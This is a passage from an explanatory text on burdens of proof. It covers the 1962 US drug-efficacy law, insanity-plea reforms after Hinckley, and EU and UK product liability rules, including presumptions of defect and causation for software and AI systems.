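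The fall in new drugs may have had other causes. The number had peaked around 1959 and was already dropping when Congress acted, perhaps because companies had used up the easier discoveries. The sedative thalidomide had also caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States, and this disaster would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the new law.

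Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas addressed some of these problems in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which began checking the safety of new drugs in 1964 but did not yet require companies to prove that the drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the 1962 law, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. The comparison is rough, because British companies also wanted to sell in America and may have changed their research to suit American rules. But it is better evidence than Peltzman's projection, and it still suggests that the law made drug research substantially more expensive.

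Whether the 1962 law did more good than harm depends on how much good the missing drugs would have done and how much harm the law prevented. Thalidomide is a weaker argument for the law than it seems. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law because she was not satisfied that it was safe. Her decision supports making companies prove safety before they sell a drug. The 1962 law added a requirement to prove that a drug works, and the best evidence for that requirement is the list of 1,051 products that did not work.

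### Fewer insanity pleas

Researchers made a similar comparison after several states moved the burden of proving insanity, which is a psychiatric question as well as a legal one. For *Before and After Hinckley* (1993), Henry Steadman and colleagues collected court records from eight states, some of which had changed their insanity laws. The defence was rare in every state. Overall, just under 1% of people charged with felonies pleaded insanity, and about a quarter of those pleas succeeded.

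New York and Georgia began requiring defendants to prove insanity by a preponderance of the evidence. Afterwards, fewer defendants pleaded insanity, but those who did were about as likely to succeed as before, and more of them had a serious mental illness. California instead narrowed its definition of insanity in 1982, which made almost no difference.

Moving the burden can have a large effect on verdicts even if the success rate of insanity pleas stays the same, because it can discourage defendants from entering them. Suppose that 100 defendants plead insanity under the old rule and 25 succeed. The new rule discourages 40 of them, and 15 of the remaining 60 succeed. The success rate is 25% in both cases, but ten fewer people are acquitted. Kaplow's argument that legal rules change what people do before they reach court applies to defence lawyers too, and to drug companies, which may abandon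 a drug without asking the FDA to approve it.

The insanity study also has confounders. John Hinckley's acquittal in 1982, after he had shot President Reagan, made the defence unpopular, and prosecutors may have become less willing to agree to it, regardless of who had the burden. Georgia also introduced a verdict of "guilty but mentally ill" that year, which gave defendants and jurors another option. Comparing Georgia with other states helps control for the change in public mood, since people there had heard about Hinckley too, but not for Georgia's second reform. The fall in pleas fits what lawyers would expect from a heavier burden, but the study cannot establish how much of the fall the burden caused.

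### Presumptions for products that are hard to understand

European courts have faced the same difficulty with product liability. A 1985 EU law made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they were not careless. A Frenchman, Mr W, developed multiple sclerosis soon after a course of hepatitis B vaccine in 1998 and 1999. Researchers had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges may infer a defect and causation without scientific proof if the evidence is serious, specific and consistent. Such evidence can include the timing of the illness and a lack of family history. But judges may not treat it as automatically enough, because the 1985 law put the burden of proof on the injured person.

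*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces that law for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a May 2026 correction). It defines "product" to include software. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive adds several presumptions. According to National Law Review, the stated reason is that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure.

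Suppose a software-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too much insulin, and she sues the manufacturer. If she can show that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's records. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she proves that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. Once she has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect.

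Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the patient may receive records that no patient could interpret. The directive then requires the court to presume a defect, causation or both if two conditions are met. First, she must face "excessive difficulties", in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. She has to argue that she faces them but does not have to prove it. Second, she must show that what she wants the court to presume is likely. According to Chambers' *Defective by design*, courts will decide case by case what counts as excessive, and machine learning is one of the technologies that could create such difficulties.

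It is unclear how much this last presumption adds. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, a claimant in Ireland, where civil courts use the balance of probabilities, would win without it. It should help more in countries such as Germany, where the judge must ordinarily be convinced that a claim is true. It might not help someone whose only evidence is a study with an R of 1.5, because the corresponding probability of 33% is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide what "likely" means.

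The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but the directive does not specify whether it must prove the opposite or only raise a serious doubt. The first standard would shift the burden of persuasion and the second only the burden of production, a difference that could decide many cases. The manufacturer also bears the burden of proof if it argues that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Proving this lets it escape liability, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

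The directive covers AI systems as software, so a claimant can use these presumptions without a special AI law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right opposed more regulation.

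Britain has left the EU but still uses a 1987 law based on the older European rules. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review of product liability in December 2025 and said it would consider whether the claimant's burden of proof was "too onerous", according to Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project*. The Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026 that closes on 14 January 2027, and it expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

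The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists its main proposals, which would extend the law to software and AI systems, and would create a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". The Commission acknowledges that claimants may struggle to prove causation as well as a defect, especially in complex technical cases. But the list does not include a presumption of causation, so a patient whose drug was presumed defective might still have to prove that it had damaged her liver.
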